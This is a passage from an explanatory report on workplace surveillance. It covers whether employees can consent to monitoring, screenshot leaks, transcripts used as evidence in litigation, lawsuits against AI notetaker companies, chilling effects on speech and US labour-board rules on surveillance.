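These findings concern names, identifiers and browsing data, and do not show that any platform sent screenshots or webcam photographs to Facebook. The number of domains overstates the number of companies, since google.com and googletagmanager.com both belong to Google. The researchers' announcement refers to "hundreds" of data brokers and big technology companies, which is hard to reconcile with 145 domains.

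Neither the announcement nor Bussewitz's article includes a reply from the vendors. They could reasonably call some of this sharing routine, since Stripe, another recipient, processes payments and many websites use Google's tools to count visitors. Sending a worker's name and employer to an advertising company is harder to justify as routine. The researchers also found that the sharing was not clearly disclosed and in some cases may contradict the platforms' privacy policies.

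Workers can do little to protect themselves from this sharing, because their employer chooses the vendor. The employer may not know about the sharing either, but is in a much better position to ask. The researchers want lawmakers to ban the sale, sharing and unlimited retention of worker data. They also want American agencies to examine whether the practices break existing laws, including the Fair Credit Reporting Act. That law covers companies that compile reports on people for purposes such as hiring, and it gives people a right to dispute mistakes.

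### When screenshots leak

The exposure at Meta stayed inside the company. In April 2025, the news site Cybernews reported that the maker of WorkComposer, a monitoring program with more than 200,000 users, had left over 21 million screenshots of employees' screens in online storage that anyone on the internet could open without a password. The maker closed off access after Cybernews contacted it.

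The leak averaged about 100 screenshots per user, roughly what Hubstaff can collect from one worker in a day. A company can therefore cause a very large leak without keeping a long history on each person.

Leaks of screenshots are particularly harmful because the pictures can reveal private information that, unlike passwords, can't be changed afterward, such as a worker's diagnosis or a message about her marriage. They also expose customers and relatives, whom the company may have no way to identify or warn.

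How long an employer keeps recordings largely determines how much a leak can expose. The forty-person firm described earlier collects 38,400 screenshots a day. A leak can expose 192,000 of them if the firm deletes them after five working days, or 9.6 million if it keeps them for a year (250 working days). Encryption helps if a thief copies the files, but not if the company gives too many people the key.

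### How transcripts become evidence

Employers are sometimes legally required to disclose recordings or transcripts. In an American lawsuit, each side can generally demand relevant documents from the other, including emails and meeting transcripts, through a process called discovery. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant records and suspend their automatic deletion. An employer that promised staff it would delete transcripts after thirty days may have to keep some of them for years.

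Before automated notetakers, disputes about a meeting usually relied on a few people's memories and rough notes. Suppose a manager says in a planning meeting that the sales team needs "younger faces", and the company dismisses a 58-year-old saleswoman three months later. Even if she wasn't in the meeting, her lawyer can ask for the transcript, which could show her a remark she might otherwise never have learned of.

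A company can also use meeting transcripts against a worker who sues over her dismissal. It can search two years of them for every time she was rude about a customer or admitted missing a target. She has to ask for the right files, while the company already has the archive and knows how to search it.

Recordings can also create legal risks for companies. American courts do not treat an employee's statement about their own work as hearsay when the other side uses it against the employer, so a recording of a frustrated engineer saying "this will never pass inspection" may become evidence in a product-safety case. The law normally protects confidential conversations with a lawyer, but the company may lose that protection if a notetaker emails the transcript to an outside consultant who was on the invitation.

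In Europe, workers can often see such records without suing, because the GDPR gives people a right to a copy of their personal data. That data can include what colleagues said about them in a meeting. The employer may remove parts to protect other people.

Anyone who relies on a transcript in court has to show that it is accurate, and the errors described earlier give the other side many grounds to challenge it. If the notetaker has deleted the audio, the court has to decide between the transcript and the memories of people who may have good reasons to remember the meeting differently.

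## Whether an employee can consent

If workers had freely agreed to be recorded, employers would have a good answer to many complaints about privacy and reuse. Reading someone's diary does not wrong her if she chose to hand it over. Employers often have a signature on file, but it is unclear how far it shows free agreement when the employer asking for it also pays the worker's wages.

### What counts as consent

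A firm that emails its staff to say it will take a screenshot every five minutes has given them notice, but it hasn't asked them anything. Those who keep working have acquiesced, which shows only that they would rather put up with the screenshots than leave. A new employee who signs a contract with a monitoring clause has accepted a term of the job, probably along with dozens of others that she couldn't change. She consents only if the firm asks whether it may take the screenshots, would accept a refusal, and gets her agreement.

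Consent is only one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. An employer that relies on legitimate interests does not need workers' permission. A worker can object, and the employer must then stop unless it has compelling reasons that override her interests. The "contract" basis covers only data that the employer needs to carry out the contract, such as a bank account number for paying wages. An employer can't justify webcam photographs on this basis just by writing them into the contract.

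### The argument that employees cannot consent

The argument runs as follows:

1. Consent is valid only if it is free.
2. Agreement is free only if the person could refuse without suffering for it.
3. An employee who refuses an employer's request puts her job, or her prospects in it, at risk.
4. An employee's agreement to monitoring is therefore not free, and her consent is not valid.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is too strong as stated, because a patient can freely consent to an operation even though refusing would leave her in pain. The surgeon did not cause the pain and won't punish her for refusing. Consent is not free when the person asking for it would penalise a refusal, as when an employer dismisses anyone who won't sign.

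An employer can reply that if needing the wages invalidated consent to monitoring, it would also void every employment contract, which few of us believe. But the law already limits what workers can sign away, including the minimum wage and basic safety, because needing a job makes it hard to bargain. Every job also requires some agreement about work and pay, while almost none requires webcam photographs. An employer that makes the photographs a condition of the job uses the worker's need for work to get them.

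The third premise is true of only some workers. A security specialist with two other job offers can refuse monitoring and be working elsewhere within a month. Her position is weaker if her visa is tied to her employer or she would lose shares by leaving. Being able to leave also doesn't mean she can refuse and stay. Meta's engineers were well paid and much in demand, but the company still gave them no opt-out on their work laptops.

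Opt-in tools are a better counterexample. If an account manager can use a notetaker for her own benefit, and her employer never learns whether she does, she loses nothing by refusing and can consent for herself. That changes once the employer publishes sign-up rates by team, or her manager asks why her notes are less detailed than her colleague's. Refusing can also become riskier when colleagues agree. If 38 of 40 remote workers accept webcam photographs, a manager may suspect the other two of hiding something.

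Paid volunteers can also consent, if the payment is on top of what they would have earned anyway. Suppose a firm offers $200 a month to anyone who lets it record their screen to train an AI agent. A clerk on $5,000 a month who declines still gets her $5,000, so the firm has made an offer rather than a threat. The next year, the firm cancels its usual 4% pay rise and keeps the $200 payment. The clerk now has to accept the recording to get money she would normally have received without it, although the form she signs may be identical to the first year's.

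Workers may still accept monitoring, but an employer can't use their consent to justify it and has to show that the monitoring is reasonable in itself. Some people find this argument paternalistic because adults may agree to work on roofs and oil rigs, so it seems insulting to tell them that they can't agree to a camera. That objection overlooks the fact that workers remain free to agree to one.

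Rejecting employees' consent can still deprive some workers of something they want. A client may insist on webcam photographs before it lets people handle its data at home, and a parent who lives two hours from the office may prefer being photographed to commuting. If the law rejects both her consent and the employer's other reasons, she loses the home job. The argument therefore supports a strong presumption against relying on employees' consent, which an employer could rebut by showing that employees lose nothing if they refuse.

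### The European rules

European law comes close to this position. Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it by a statement or a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Consent is not free if the person can't refuse or withdraw without detriment. The employer must be able to prove it obtained consent, must keep the request separate from other matters, and must make withdrawing as easy as agreeing. For sensitive data, such as health information, consent must also be explicit.

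The EU's data-protection authorities applied these conditions to work in Opinion 2/2017, which concluded that employees can almost never give, refuse or withdraw consent freely, because they depend on their employer. Consent can be valid only in exceptional cases, where accepting or refusing has no consequences at all. The European Data Protection Board, which brings the same authorities together, repeated the point in its Guidelines 05/2020. It considers workers unlikely to respond freely when their employer asks them to consent to camera monitoring, and says that consent should not be the legal basis for most uses of employees' data.

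The guidelines give an example of valid consent. A film crew is coming to part of an office, and the employer asks the staff who sit there whether they mind appearing in the background. Anyone who minds gets an equivalent desk elsewhere until the crew has left. The filming is short, and the employer learns nothing from it about anyone's work. An employer could not easily offer the same choice with webcam monitoring, because it usually wants to watch everyone.

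German law is somewhat more open to consent at work. The worker's dependence and the circumstances in which she agreed must be considered, but her consent may be voluntary if she gains a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer want the same thing. The $200 volunteer would have a fair chance of meeting that test in the first year.

Monitoring can be lawful without valid consent if the employer has another legal basis. For example, a hospital that logs who opens patients' records does not need the nurses' permission, because it can rely on a legal duty or on legitimate interests. A court would then ask whether the logging is proportionate. For most monitoring, the validity of consent affects only which justification the employer has to give.

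However, the employer must choose that justification before it starts monitoring. According to the guidelines, an employer that relied on consent cannot switch to another basis if the consent proves invalid. A firm that tells workers it records them because they agreed, but would have recorded them anyway, misleads them about their power to stop it. In 2019 the Greek data-protection authority fined PwC Business Solutions €150,000 for similarly asking employees to consent to uses of their data that really rested on other grounds.

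### What gets in the way of a meaningful yes

In *Can Workers Meaningfully Consent to Workplace Wellbeing Technologies?*, Chowdhary, Suh and colleagues (2023) asked 15 people from 10 organisations, in the United States, Britain, Canada and India, what would make it hard to give consent at work. They held five group discussions and one interview, each lasting about 90 minutes. They sought out managers, AI developers, legal and policy specialists, and people such as union organisers who had negotiated over privacy with someone more powerful.

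Participants imagined that their employer had introduced "Amellio", an invented app that collects data through a work computer and a wearable sensor and gives workers insights into their wellbeing. Nobody has to use it, but managers encourage it. The discussion used five conditions that Planned Parenthood, an American reproductive-health organisation, developed to explain sexual consent:

| Condition | What participants thought undermined it |
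|---|---|
| Freely given | Fear of disappointing a manager, harming the relationship or losing the job |
| Reversible | Software that asks once and then offers no clear way to review or withdraw the agreement |
| Informed | Not knowing one's rights, how the software works or what the employer does with the data |
| Enthusiastic | Agreeing as a trade-off to get something useful, or because a manager is keen |
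| Specific | An all-or-nothing choice between sharing every kind of data and not using the app |

Participants disagreed about whether consent must be enthusiastic. Some thought a worker could reasonably be neutral about a tool she found useful, which seems right, since people validly consent to dental work without looking forward to it. To make consent specific, a redesigned consent screen let workers choose which data to share, but some developers in the groups doubted whether an AI system could always work properly with one source removed.

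The researchers also proposed a conversation in which the worker could raise concerns with her manager and one of the app's developers. Attending would itself reveal that she had concerns. One participant would not explain their concerns to a manager because doing so would disclose that they were autistic. Another, with experience as a union organiser, pointed out that the manager would not be obliged to answer truthfully.

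Participants suggested that workers meet managers in groups, or talk to a mentor who doesn't supervise them. One thought managers should never learn who had signed up, and added that an employer who cared about health could give each worker $500 to spend on it. The employer would then collect no data, so workers wouldn't need to consent.

The study is good evidence about the kinds of pressure that workers anticipate, but it had only fifteen participants, so it cannot show how common each kind is, and none of them had to refuse a real request. All were white or Asian and highly educated, with expertise in software, privacy or AI. They may have noticed technical problems that a call-centre worker would miss, and may have had less reason to fear dismissal than such a worker would.

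Later surveys have the same weakness. Most of the automotive engineering staff in the 2025 survey described earlier were willing to have meetings recorded for minutes, but ticking "no" on a researcher's questionnaire is much easier than saying no to a manager. An employer could test how much this matters by offering the same optional tool to similar teams and showing managers the list of participants in only half of the teams. If 90% joined where managers could see the list and 60% joined where they couldn't, about a third of the agreements in the first group would probably be due to the managers' ability to see who joined.

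### Refusing the webcam at Sutherland

Glennis Von Sander-Timinski says she lost her job after refusing to be photographed by her employer's software. In a New Jersey lawsuit, reported in Tech Times UK's *Remote Employee Fired After Refusing To Be Photographed by an AI Tool* (2026), she alleges that she had worked from home for Sutherland Healthcare Solutions since 2018 and had received positive reviews. In August 2026 the company told her it would start using Sentinel AI, a program that would photograph her through her webcam about every three minutes, or 160 times a day.

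She has lupus, an autoimmune disease, and feared that the pressure would cause a flare-up. According to the lawsuit, her doctor asked the company to make the monitoring intermittent or less frequent because it was worsening her anxiety and her lupus. She says Sutherland told her to accept the monitoring, come to the office every day or face dismissal. The office was a six-hour round trip from her home. The company dismissed her on 8 September, after she had worked for more than a decade for Sutherland and a business it had acquired.

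These are allegations, and Sutherland may have a different account. In a Q&A from the Covid-19 pandemic, years before this dispute, the company wrote that its offices have access cards and surveillance cameras and restrict mobile phones, and that clients need similar assurance when staff handle confidential data at home. The photographs are meant to show that only the authorised employee is at the computer and that nobody is reading or photographing the screen. The camera follows the shift schedule and takes no pictures while the computer is locked.

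That is a more serious aim than checking whether someone looks busy, and Sutherland can argue that nobody had to accept the webcam because employees could work in the office. That might have been a real choice for a colleague who lived ten minutes away, but if the lawsuit is accurate, Von Sander-Timinski would have had to travel six hours a day. The same signed form could therefore reflect free consent from one worker but not from the other.

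Sutherland also says in its answers that employees must sign a digital consent form when they first log in. An undated form from Sutherland names a different company in the group, so it may not be the one that Von Sander-Timinski saw. It allows pictures "every minute, every hour or as needed", storage for a year or longer, and sharing with clients on request. The worker also agrees that the surveillance will not violate her privacy rights as long as it serves legitimate business needs. The form uses the word "consent", but it is mainly a notice and a waiver. It does not mention withdrawing consent or what happens to someone who declines.

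In the same document, Sutherland was asked about Europe's stricter rules and answered that "if an employee consents, we can still do it", comparing the photographs to cameras in shops and airports. European regulators hold that an employee's consent usually isn't a valid basis for such monitoring. The comparison doesn't support the argument from consent either, because a shop that films its customers doesn't normally rely on their consent.

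The lawsuit may not settle whether employees can refuse webcam photographs. Her lawyers argue that Sutherland failed to make a reasonable accommodation for her health under the New Jersey Law Against Discrimination, and she could win on that ground without the court deciding the broader question. A healthy colleague with the same objection to a camera in the bedroom could not bring this claim.

In the Dutch case against Chetu described earlier, the employee who refused to stay on webcam all day did not have to be ill to win. Fisher Phillips' *US Company's Mandatory Video Surveillance Violated Dutch Remote Worker's Fundamental Right* explains that the court applied the right to private life directly because it found that Dutch law had no protection against the "mere observation of the employee".

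### American laws that require notice

Several American states require employers to tell workers about monitoring but not to get their consent. In New York, a private employer that monitors phone calls, email or internet use must give new employees written notice, get them to acknowledge it, and post the notice where staff can see it. The acknowledgement confirms that the worker received the notice, but the law gives her no right to refuse the monitoring. An employer that breaks the law faces a civil penalty of at most $500 for a first offence. Littler's *Maine Joins Three Northeastern States Regulating Workplace Electronic Monitoring* lists similar notice requirements in Connecticut and Delaware.

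Notice laws do have some value. They make secret monitoring riskier for employers, and they don't imply that the worker had a choice, as a compulsory consent form does.

Maine requires employers to tell workers before surveillance begins and to repeat the notice in writing every year. According to the Maine Legislature's summary, workers may also decline to install monitoring apps on their own devices, and employers may not use audiovisual monitoring in a worker's home or car. The Maine Department of Labor's workplace poster, *Maine Employer Surveillance* (2026), includes an exception for monitoring that the employee's duties require.

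An employer like Sutherland would use that exception to argue that people who handle confidential data at home cannot do the job securely without a camera. Someone in Von Sander-Timinski's position could answer that she had done the job for eight years without one.

### Recording other people's voices

Audio raises a further problem, because when an employee agrees to be recorded, everyone she talks to is recorded too. Bloomberg Government's *AI Notetaking Poses Wiretapping, Discovery, and Ethical Pitfalls* describes two approaches in American law. In a one-party state, a person may record a conversation if one participant consents, and that participant can be the person recording. An all-party state requires everyone's consent, so someone who runs a notetaker on a five-person call needs the other four to agree.

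Federal law allows a conversation to be recorded if one participant consents, unless the recording is made to commit a separate crime or civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential conversation. A company whose calls cross state lines may have to follow the stricter rule even when it doesn't know where every participant is.

Recording ambient audio can break even the weaker rule, which requires the consent of only one party. A home worker can consent to the recording of her own call with a client, but if her microphone picks up her husband on the phone in the next room, neither party to that conversation has agreed. Her employer could not rely on her consent to record his call, although a court might first ask whether her husband could reasonably expect nobody to be listening.

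People who notice that a meeting is being recorded may say nothing. Epstein Becker Green, a law firm, notes that participants may feel pressure to accept a notetaker because objecting would disrupt the meeting, especially if someone more senior is running it. American courts sometimes infer consent from such behaviour. Paul Hastings' *AI Transcription Tools* cites a 2023 decision in which a California appeals court upheld the dismissal of a claim against HSBC because the plaintiff had implicitly consented to call recording. Conduct that the GDPR would treat as mere acquiescence can therefore count as consent even in a state that requires every party to consent.

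Consent to recording may not cover everything that happens to the recording afterwards. *The Call is Coming from Inside the AI as Wiretap Claims Multiply* (Bleicher and Landis, 2026) describes a lawsuit by a woman who phoned a Chipotle restaurant and heard an announcement that the call would be recorded. An AI agent made by SoundHound answered. She argues that she did not learn from the announcement that an outside AI company would receive the conversation and use it to improve its own models.

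Illinois has a separate law for biometric identifiers, including voiceprints and measurements of a face or hand. Before collecting an identifier, a company must tell the person in writing why it is collecting it and how long it will use it, and must get a written release. The company must also publish a policy for destroying the data within three years of the person's last contact with it. The law does not treat an ordinary photograph as a biometric identifier, but it may still cover software that measures the face in the photograph. Sutherland says that Sentinel checks 16 points on a face to tell a real face from a picture.

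The Illinois law's definition of a written release includes one that an employee signs as a condition of employment, a form of consent that European regulators consider invalid. An employer in Illinois can therefore require a voiceprint and dismiss anyone who won't sign. The law gives more protection to clients and other outsiders on the call, because they have no employment contract that could include the release.

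### The lawsuits over AI notetakers

The people suing the makers of AI notetakers say that software recorded them because somebody else had agreed to it:

| Company | Main allegation | Laws | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Otter | Recorded people without their consent and used the conversations to train AI | Federal wiretap law, California recording law, Illinois biometric law | A judge let the core claims proceed on 13 August 2026 |
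| Fireflies | Made voiceprints of people who had given no written consent | Illinois biometric law | Filed in December 2025, with no ruling on the merits by mid-August 2026 |
| Granola | Transcribed people who could not tell that it was running | Federal wiretap law, California recording law | Filed on 30 July 2026 and still at the complaint stage in late October |

The Otter case combines four lawsuits. Justin Brewer, who filed *Brewer v. Otter.ai* (2025), never had an Otter account and says that another participant's bot recorded him on a call. Otter replied that it only provides a service to the person who invites it. On this view, Otter is a recording tool, like a tape recorder, and is not itself eavesdropping.

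Baird Holm's *Core Privacy Claims Against AI Note Taking Platform Survive Dismissal* (2026) explains why the judge, Eumi Lee, did not accept this at such an early stage. The plaintiffs had plausibly alleged that Otter kept the conversations and used them for its own purposes, including developing AI, which a tape recorder does not do. If the plaintiffs prove what they allege, a court could treat Otter as an outsider listening in that needs separate consent.

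The judge ruled only on whether the case could continue, so Otter may still win. According to O'Connell's *Your AI Notetaker Just Became A Liability*, she dismissed the claims under computer-access laws and let only one plaintiff keep a claim for invasion of privacy, because that person had described a call with a medical provider. Calling a conversation "sensitive" was not enough. MLex's *US judge allows core privacy claims against Otter.ai to proceed* (2026) adds that the plaintiffs may amend their complaint.

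The one-party rule is an obstacle to the federal claims against Otter and Granola, because the person who started each notetaker had agreed to it. The plaintiffs rely on the exception for recordings made to commit another wrong. The day before the Otter decision, Barnes & Thornburg doubted that this argument would succeed, because the federal appeals court for California requires a wrongful purpose beyond the recording itself. Judge Lee nevertheless found the theory plausible in Otter's case, according to O'Connell. That should help the plaintiff suing Granola, who also alleges that the company uses meeting data to improve its models by default on some plans.

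Other courts may disagree. Holland & Knight (2026) reports early rulings for both sides in lawsuits over AI that listens to calls. One ruling placed AI transcription within a federal exception for the ordinary course of business.

The Fireflies complaint in Illinois is simpler, because state law does not let one person consent for the others. Katelin Cruz says a Fireflies assistant recorded her at a nonprofit group's online meeting in November 2025, and its speaker-recognition feature made a voiceprint of her. She had no Fireflies account and says she signed nothing.

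Notetaker companies tend to leave getting consent to their users. Otter tells account holders to "make sure you have the necessary permissions", and ZwillGen's *The First Major AI Meeting Assistant Lawsuit* (2026) notes that Otter's policy makes customers responsible for getting consent from co-workers and others. At work, a junior employee whose manager wants a transcript may have to ask an important client for permission. She risks annoying the client by asking, or breaking the law by recording without asking.

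Consent is easier to withdraw when everyone affected can switch the software off. Bleicher and Landis report that in a case about Google's Gemini features, a court held that users could not seek an injunction, partly because they could switch the features off themselves. Someone on a call with a Granola user cannot switch Granola off. Morrison Foerster's *A MoFo Privacy Minute Q&A* says that some notetakers let only the host or subscriber control the settings, while others let every participant pause or stop the transcription. A junior employee may still hesitate to stop it if the whole meeting can see who did.

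## How being recorded changes what people say and do

A junior employee who doesn't dare stop a notetaker may say less while it runs. She might not ask a question that would show she hasn't followed the plan, or might keep a doubt about her manager's figures to herself, and nobody who reads the transcript later will know anything is missing.

A chilling effect occurs when people refrain from lawful and valuable conduct because they expect it to be recorded. This harms the worker, who goes without help, and her colleagues and employer, who never hear what she would have said.

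### Deterrence, stress and working to a measure

Monitoring has a chilling effect when it discourages people from doing things they have a right to do. The restaurant staff who stole less once software was checking the sales data were not chilled in this sense, because they had no right to steal. The same camera can both deter misconduct and chill legitimate behaviour. For example, a cashier may stop taking money from the till and also stop telling her colleagues what she earns.

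Surveys that link monitoring with stress don't measure its chilling effect, which is a change in what people say or do, not in how they feel. One employee may hate the webcam and still speak freely, while another may calmly decide never to mention her health at work again.

People who work to a measure do more of whatever the employer counts, like the salespeople who made extra visits for the GPS, while people under a chilling effect do less of whatever might look bad. A call-centre agent may do both, ending calls early to improve her average and no longer asking a colleague for advice because the line is always recording.

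A camera can have a chilling effect if people believe it is recording them, even if it isn't. If staff don't know that a meeting-room camera broke a year ago, they may still avoid criticising the director there. A working camera that nobody suspects invades people's privacy without having this effect. Once somebody finds it, staff may start to suspect that other objects in the building, such as smoke detectors, contain cameras too.

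If a recorder deletes its files every evening, workers who know and believe this have less reason to fear that someone will dig up a remark years later. They may still hold back if a manager can listen before the files are deleted, or if the software keeps a summary after deleting the audio.

### Why a small risk can be enough

In an ordinary meeting, people can see who is listening. If a joke falls flat, the speaker can apologise or explain. A recording adds people she can't see, such as next year's manager or a lawyer, and perhaps software that will rank staff by criteria that don't exist yet. She can't adapt her words to all of them, so her safest choice is to avoid saying anything that could look bad to any of them.

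Even a small risk of being penalized for a recorded remark can keep an employee quiet. Suppose an engineer wants to ask why a product is skipping a test. The answer would save her some confusion, which is worth $20 to her, and it would be worth $500 to the team. She thinks there is a 1% chance that someone will later find the question in a transcript, decide she is incompetent and deny her a promotion worth $10,000. Her expected loss is $100, so she keeps quiet. Without a transcript, she thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that someone will remember the question and deny her the promotion because of it. Her expected loss would be $10, so she would ask.

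People rarely make such calculations, but the example shows that a sensible person may stay silent even when speaking would be better for the group, because she would bear nearly all the risk and get little of the benefit.

The effect of recording on dissent in meetings is harder to predict, because a recorded objection can look obstructive if the plan succeeds and wise if it fails. Some people will therefore keep quiet, while others will object more formally than usual so that nobody can blame them later.

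Recording could similarly lead employees to give more official safety warnings and admit fewer mistakes. A nurse may be glad to have a record that she warned her manager about a faulty pump. She may be less willing to mention that she nearly gave a patient the wrong dose, even though her colleagues could learn more from the near miss.

Recording can also discourage people from getting help. A home worker whose microphone is always on may put off calling a clinic that is open only during her shift, or wait until the weekend to ask a lawyer about unpaid overtime. If the deadline for her claim is Friday, she could lose the money.

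### The factory behind a curtain

People may also avoid trying a better way of working if it breaks the official procedure. *The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) studied this at a mobile phone factory in southern China with 14,000 workers. Managers could see across the factory floor and tell people's jobs from the colour of their hats. Three students who had grown up in China took jobs on the assembly lines, and only three senior managers there knew who they were.

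In about 800 hours of observation, the students found that workers hid their best techniques. One task was to fit covers with barcode stickers onto circuit boards. The workers had a shortcut that one student judged at least four times faster than the official method, but they were wary of using it when a supervisor was nearby. They earned a flat rate for each shift, so they had no financial reason to invent shortcuts. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and workers told the students that explaining a new method to managers was more trouble than hiding it.

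Bernstein then ran an experiment on lines that made 3G data cards. A worker had remarked that her line could be much more productive behind curtains, so he put curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had two crews, which gave him four crews behind curtains and 28 without them. He measured how many units without defects they made per hour:

| Crews | Before the curtains | After |
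|---|---|---|
| Behind curtains, began on the day shift | 215.4 | 238.0 |
| Behind curtains, began on the night shift | 216.7 | 242.1 |
| No curtains, began on the day shift | 219.5 | 216.6 |
| No curtains, began on the night shift | 218.6 | 217.3 |

Crews behind the curtains increased their output by 14.5 to 24.9 units an hour (roughly 7% to 12%) relative to the other crews, depending on the statistical model. The size of the gain is uncertain because only two lines had curtains. One of the more cautious estimates was 21 units, with a standard error of almost 10.

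People sometimes work harder because they know researchers are studying them. Bernstein tried to rule this out by checking the night crews, who thought the curtains were for something the day shift was doing. Their output rose too. However, the crews swapped shifts about once a month, so this check is not perfect.

Workers gave three reasons for the improvement and thought they mattered about equally. They could make small adjustments when something went wrong, they could try out ideas before having to explain them, and fewer people interrupted them. Fewer interruptions helped partly by giving workers quiet, so the chilling effect doesn't explain the whole improvement. But the crews did experiment more, and the students listed 16 innovations from the first week. On one line, workers copied down English error messages that they couldn't read, and an engineer translated them so that the workers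 could fix simple faults themselves.

Managers could still track output electronically throughout the experiment, and analysts noticed the improvement after about a month. The results therefore support giving people some privacy in how they work, but are not an argument against measuring their output.

An employer could object that workers' secret methods aren't always good. Some workers cut the fingertips off their protective gloves to work faster. They said many tasks didn't need gloves, but a manager can't check that claim without seeing the work.

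It is also unclear how well the findings carry over to monitoring software. A screenshot doesn't interrupt anyone, so it could do less harm than a supervisor who stops to chat. But the factory workers could go back to their shortcuts once the supervisor left, which they couldn't do if software recorded them all day.

### What monitored workers report

Sum, Shi and Fox (2025), in *It's Always a Losing Game*, analysed 200 Reddit posts about surveillance at work and interviewed ten workers and managers in six countries. A man in India who trained chatbots under Hubstaff's monitoring had to keep his productivity score at 85%. He learned of this requirement only from colleagues whom the company had disciplined. He still didn't know how the company calculated the score, so he could not tell which harmless actions might count against him.

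A marketing coordinator in Mexico stopped her work timer whenever she went to the toilet, and felt unable to take a full lunch hour because it would make her day longer. A colleague who had finished all her work clicked at random so that the software would count her as active. The clicking is a clear case of working to a measure. The coordinator's reluctance to take a full lunch hour is closer to a chilling effect, since a break is lawful and useful, but it also comes from the way the software counts time.

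Another interviewee, who had been both an employee and a manager in the Canadian government, said monitoring led to invasive questions for people whose behaviour was unusual. Someone with irritable bowel syndrome, for example, might have to explain frequent trips to the toilet.

These accounts cannot show how common such behaviour is. Sum and colleagues searched Reddit for words such as "spy", "micromanage" and "bossware", and used the word "surveillance" when recruiting participants, which probably attracted workers who disliked monitoring. They accepted this bias because they wanted to study resistance to monitoring.

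The British domestic workers in *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* described being on camera as close to a constant performance. "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself," one said. Others feared that taking a break or missing an alert would make them look lazy. Some cameras could detect a baby crying, and workers worried that employers would judge them by how fast they responded.

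The worker who described acting for the camera had also found a former worker's data on her employer's smart speaker. She worried that a record of her own habits and routines would stay there after she left. A promise to delete everything each evening might not reassure someone in her position much.

Performing for a camera can improve behavior, as when a tired nanny is more patient with a child. But she may also stop singing silly songs or let the child climb less, which is a chilling effect. The study relies on 18 workers' accounts of their own behavior, so it cannot show how often either happens.

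Evidence about AI transcription is thinner. Bernstein studied people who could see an assembly line, while the interviews mostly concern cameras and activity tracking. None of these studies compares meetings transcribed by software with similar meetings that aren't. Tech Brew mentions people who add "I do not consent to transcribing or recording" to their names on Zoom, so some people object openly, but this doesn't show how many others quietly say less. It is plausible that AI notetakers discourage awkward questions, but these sources don't estimate how much.

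### Organising and talking about pay

American labour law treats something like a chilling effect as a legal wrong. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees when they organise a union or act together over their working conditions, including by discussing their pay. Employers may not interfere with these activities or coerce the people involved. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which applies the law, can find a violation if an employer spies on such activities or merely creates the impression that it is spying.

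The US National Labor Relations Board asks whether the employer's words or conduct would lead reasonable employees to assume that their union activities are under surveillance. It doesn't matter whether a supervisor saw anything. A manager who falsely claims to have read the union's group chat could therefore break the law, because the claim can discourage employees from speaking, much as a camera can even when it is broken.

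The current Board still applies this rule. On 2 July 2026, the NLRB (2026) found that a security guard at an Amazon site on Staten Island had unlawfully watched an employee's union activities, and that another guard had created the impression of surveillance. In August, the NLRB (2026) found that a Smoothie King business in Georgia had unlawfully banned staff from discussing pay, but the business had not answered the complaint.

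Courts may require more than the National Labor Relations Board does before finding that an employer created an impression of surveillance. In September 2026, a federal appeals court refused to enforce the Board's finding that Starbucks had created such an impression at a café in Wichita, where a manager had told an employee that there was "talk going around" about organising. Judge Higginson (2026), in *Starbucks Corporation v. National Labor Relations Board*, explained that showing a general awareness of union activity is not enough, and that the employer's conduct must also tend to coerce employees or interfere with their rights.

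This rule is harder to use against software that records everyone for an ordinary business reason. In 2022, Jennifer Abruzzo, then the NLRB's general counsel and chief prosecutor, sent her staff a memo on electronic monitoring. According to the National Law Review, she argued that recording conversations and monitoring computers could deter employees from acting together. She favoured a presumption that such monitoring was unlawful, which employers could rebut. Venable's *Acting NLRB GC Cowen Rescinds Multiple Abruzzo-Era Memos* (2025) reports that William Cowen, the acting general counsel, withdrew the memo after the change of administration.

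A federal appeals court in Washington has also rejected an attempt to extend the rule to video monitoring, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *NLRB's Recent Move to Reduce Employers' Ability to Monitor Employee Productivity*. An employer whose routine screenshots happen to capture a chat about a union is therefore probably in a much stronger legal position than one that searches for such chats.

In June 2025, Cowen, the acting general counsel of the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), argued that secretly recording collective bargaining always breaks the law. One of his reasons was that honest dialogue may give way to "a formalistic monologue of posturing and speechmaking", as quoted in Burr & Forman's *NLRB GC Declares Secret Recordings in Bargaining a Per Se NLRA Violation*. He also cited the spread of AI and personal recording devices as a reason for a clear rule, according to Labor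 Relations Update's *NLRB Acting GC Secret Recordings of Negotiations Violate NLRA* (2025).

If a possible recording makes experienced negotiators guarded, it could easily do the same to a clerk who wants to ask a colleague about pay. An employer could reply that negotiators have a special legal duty to bargain in good faith, and that Cowen was concerned with secret recordings, whereas most employers announce their monitoring. Announcing the monitoring is more honest, but it also lets the clerk know when to avoid the subject.

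The surveillance rule does not seem to be an immediate target for change. In *Further Guidance Regarding General Counsel Priorities* (2026), Carey, the current general counsel, lists decisions she wants the Board to reconsider. The rule isn't on her list, although she says the list is incomplete.

Other protections look less secure. Republicans have held three of the Board's four filled seats since August 2026, and Parsons Behle & Latimer's *A New NLRB Majority and a Long List of Precedents* says they may revisit a 2022 decision that employees' secret workplace recordings can be protected. Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reports that the new majority has already removed tests that gave workers some leeway for outbursts during protected activity. A transcript of an angry argument about pay is therefore a greater risk to a worker than it used to be.

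According to Law360's *NLRB Backs Tesla In Workplace Tech Rule Row*, the Board has also upheld Tesla's limits on the use of its technology at a New York plant where employees were organising. Workers who want to discuss a union have good reason to use their own phones. Colleagues who know each other can do this easily, but a remote worker may be able to reach people only through the company's chat.

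### Protection, habit and speech better left unsaid

Recording can make some people freer to speak. A manager who belittles a trainee in private meetings may stop if software transcribes the meetings, and the trainee may then ask more questions. Some of the domestic workers saw camera footage as useful evidence in disputes, for instance when a child remembered an incident differently. People can also use recordings to correct software's mistakes. A customer-service worker told Sum and colleagues that AI software had wrongly flagged her as angry three times in one call, and a supervisor who listened to the call could have heard that she wasn't.

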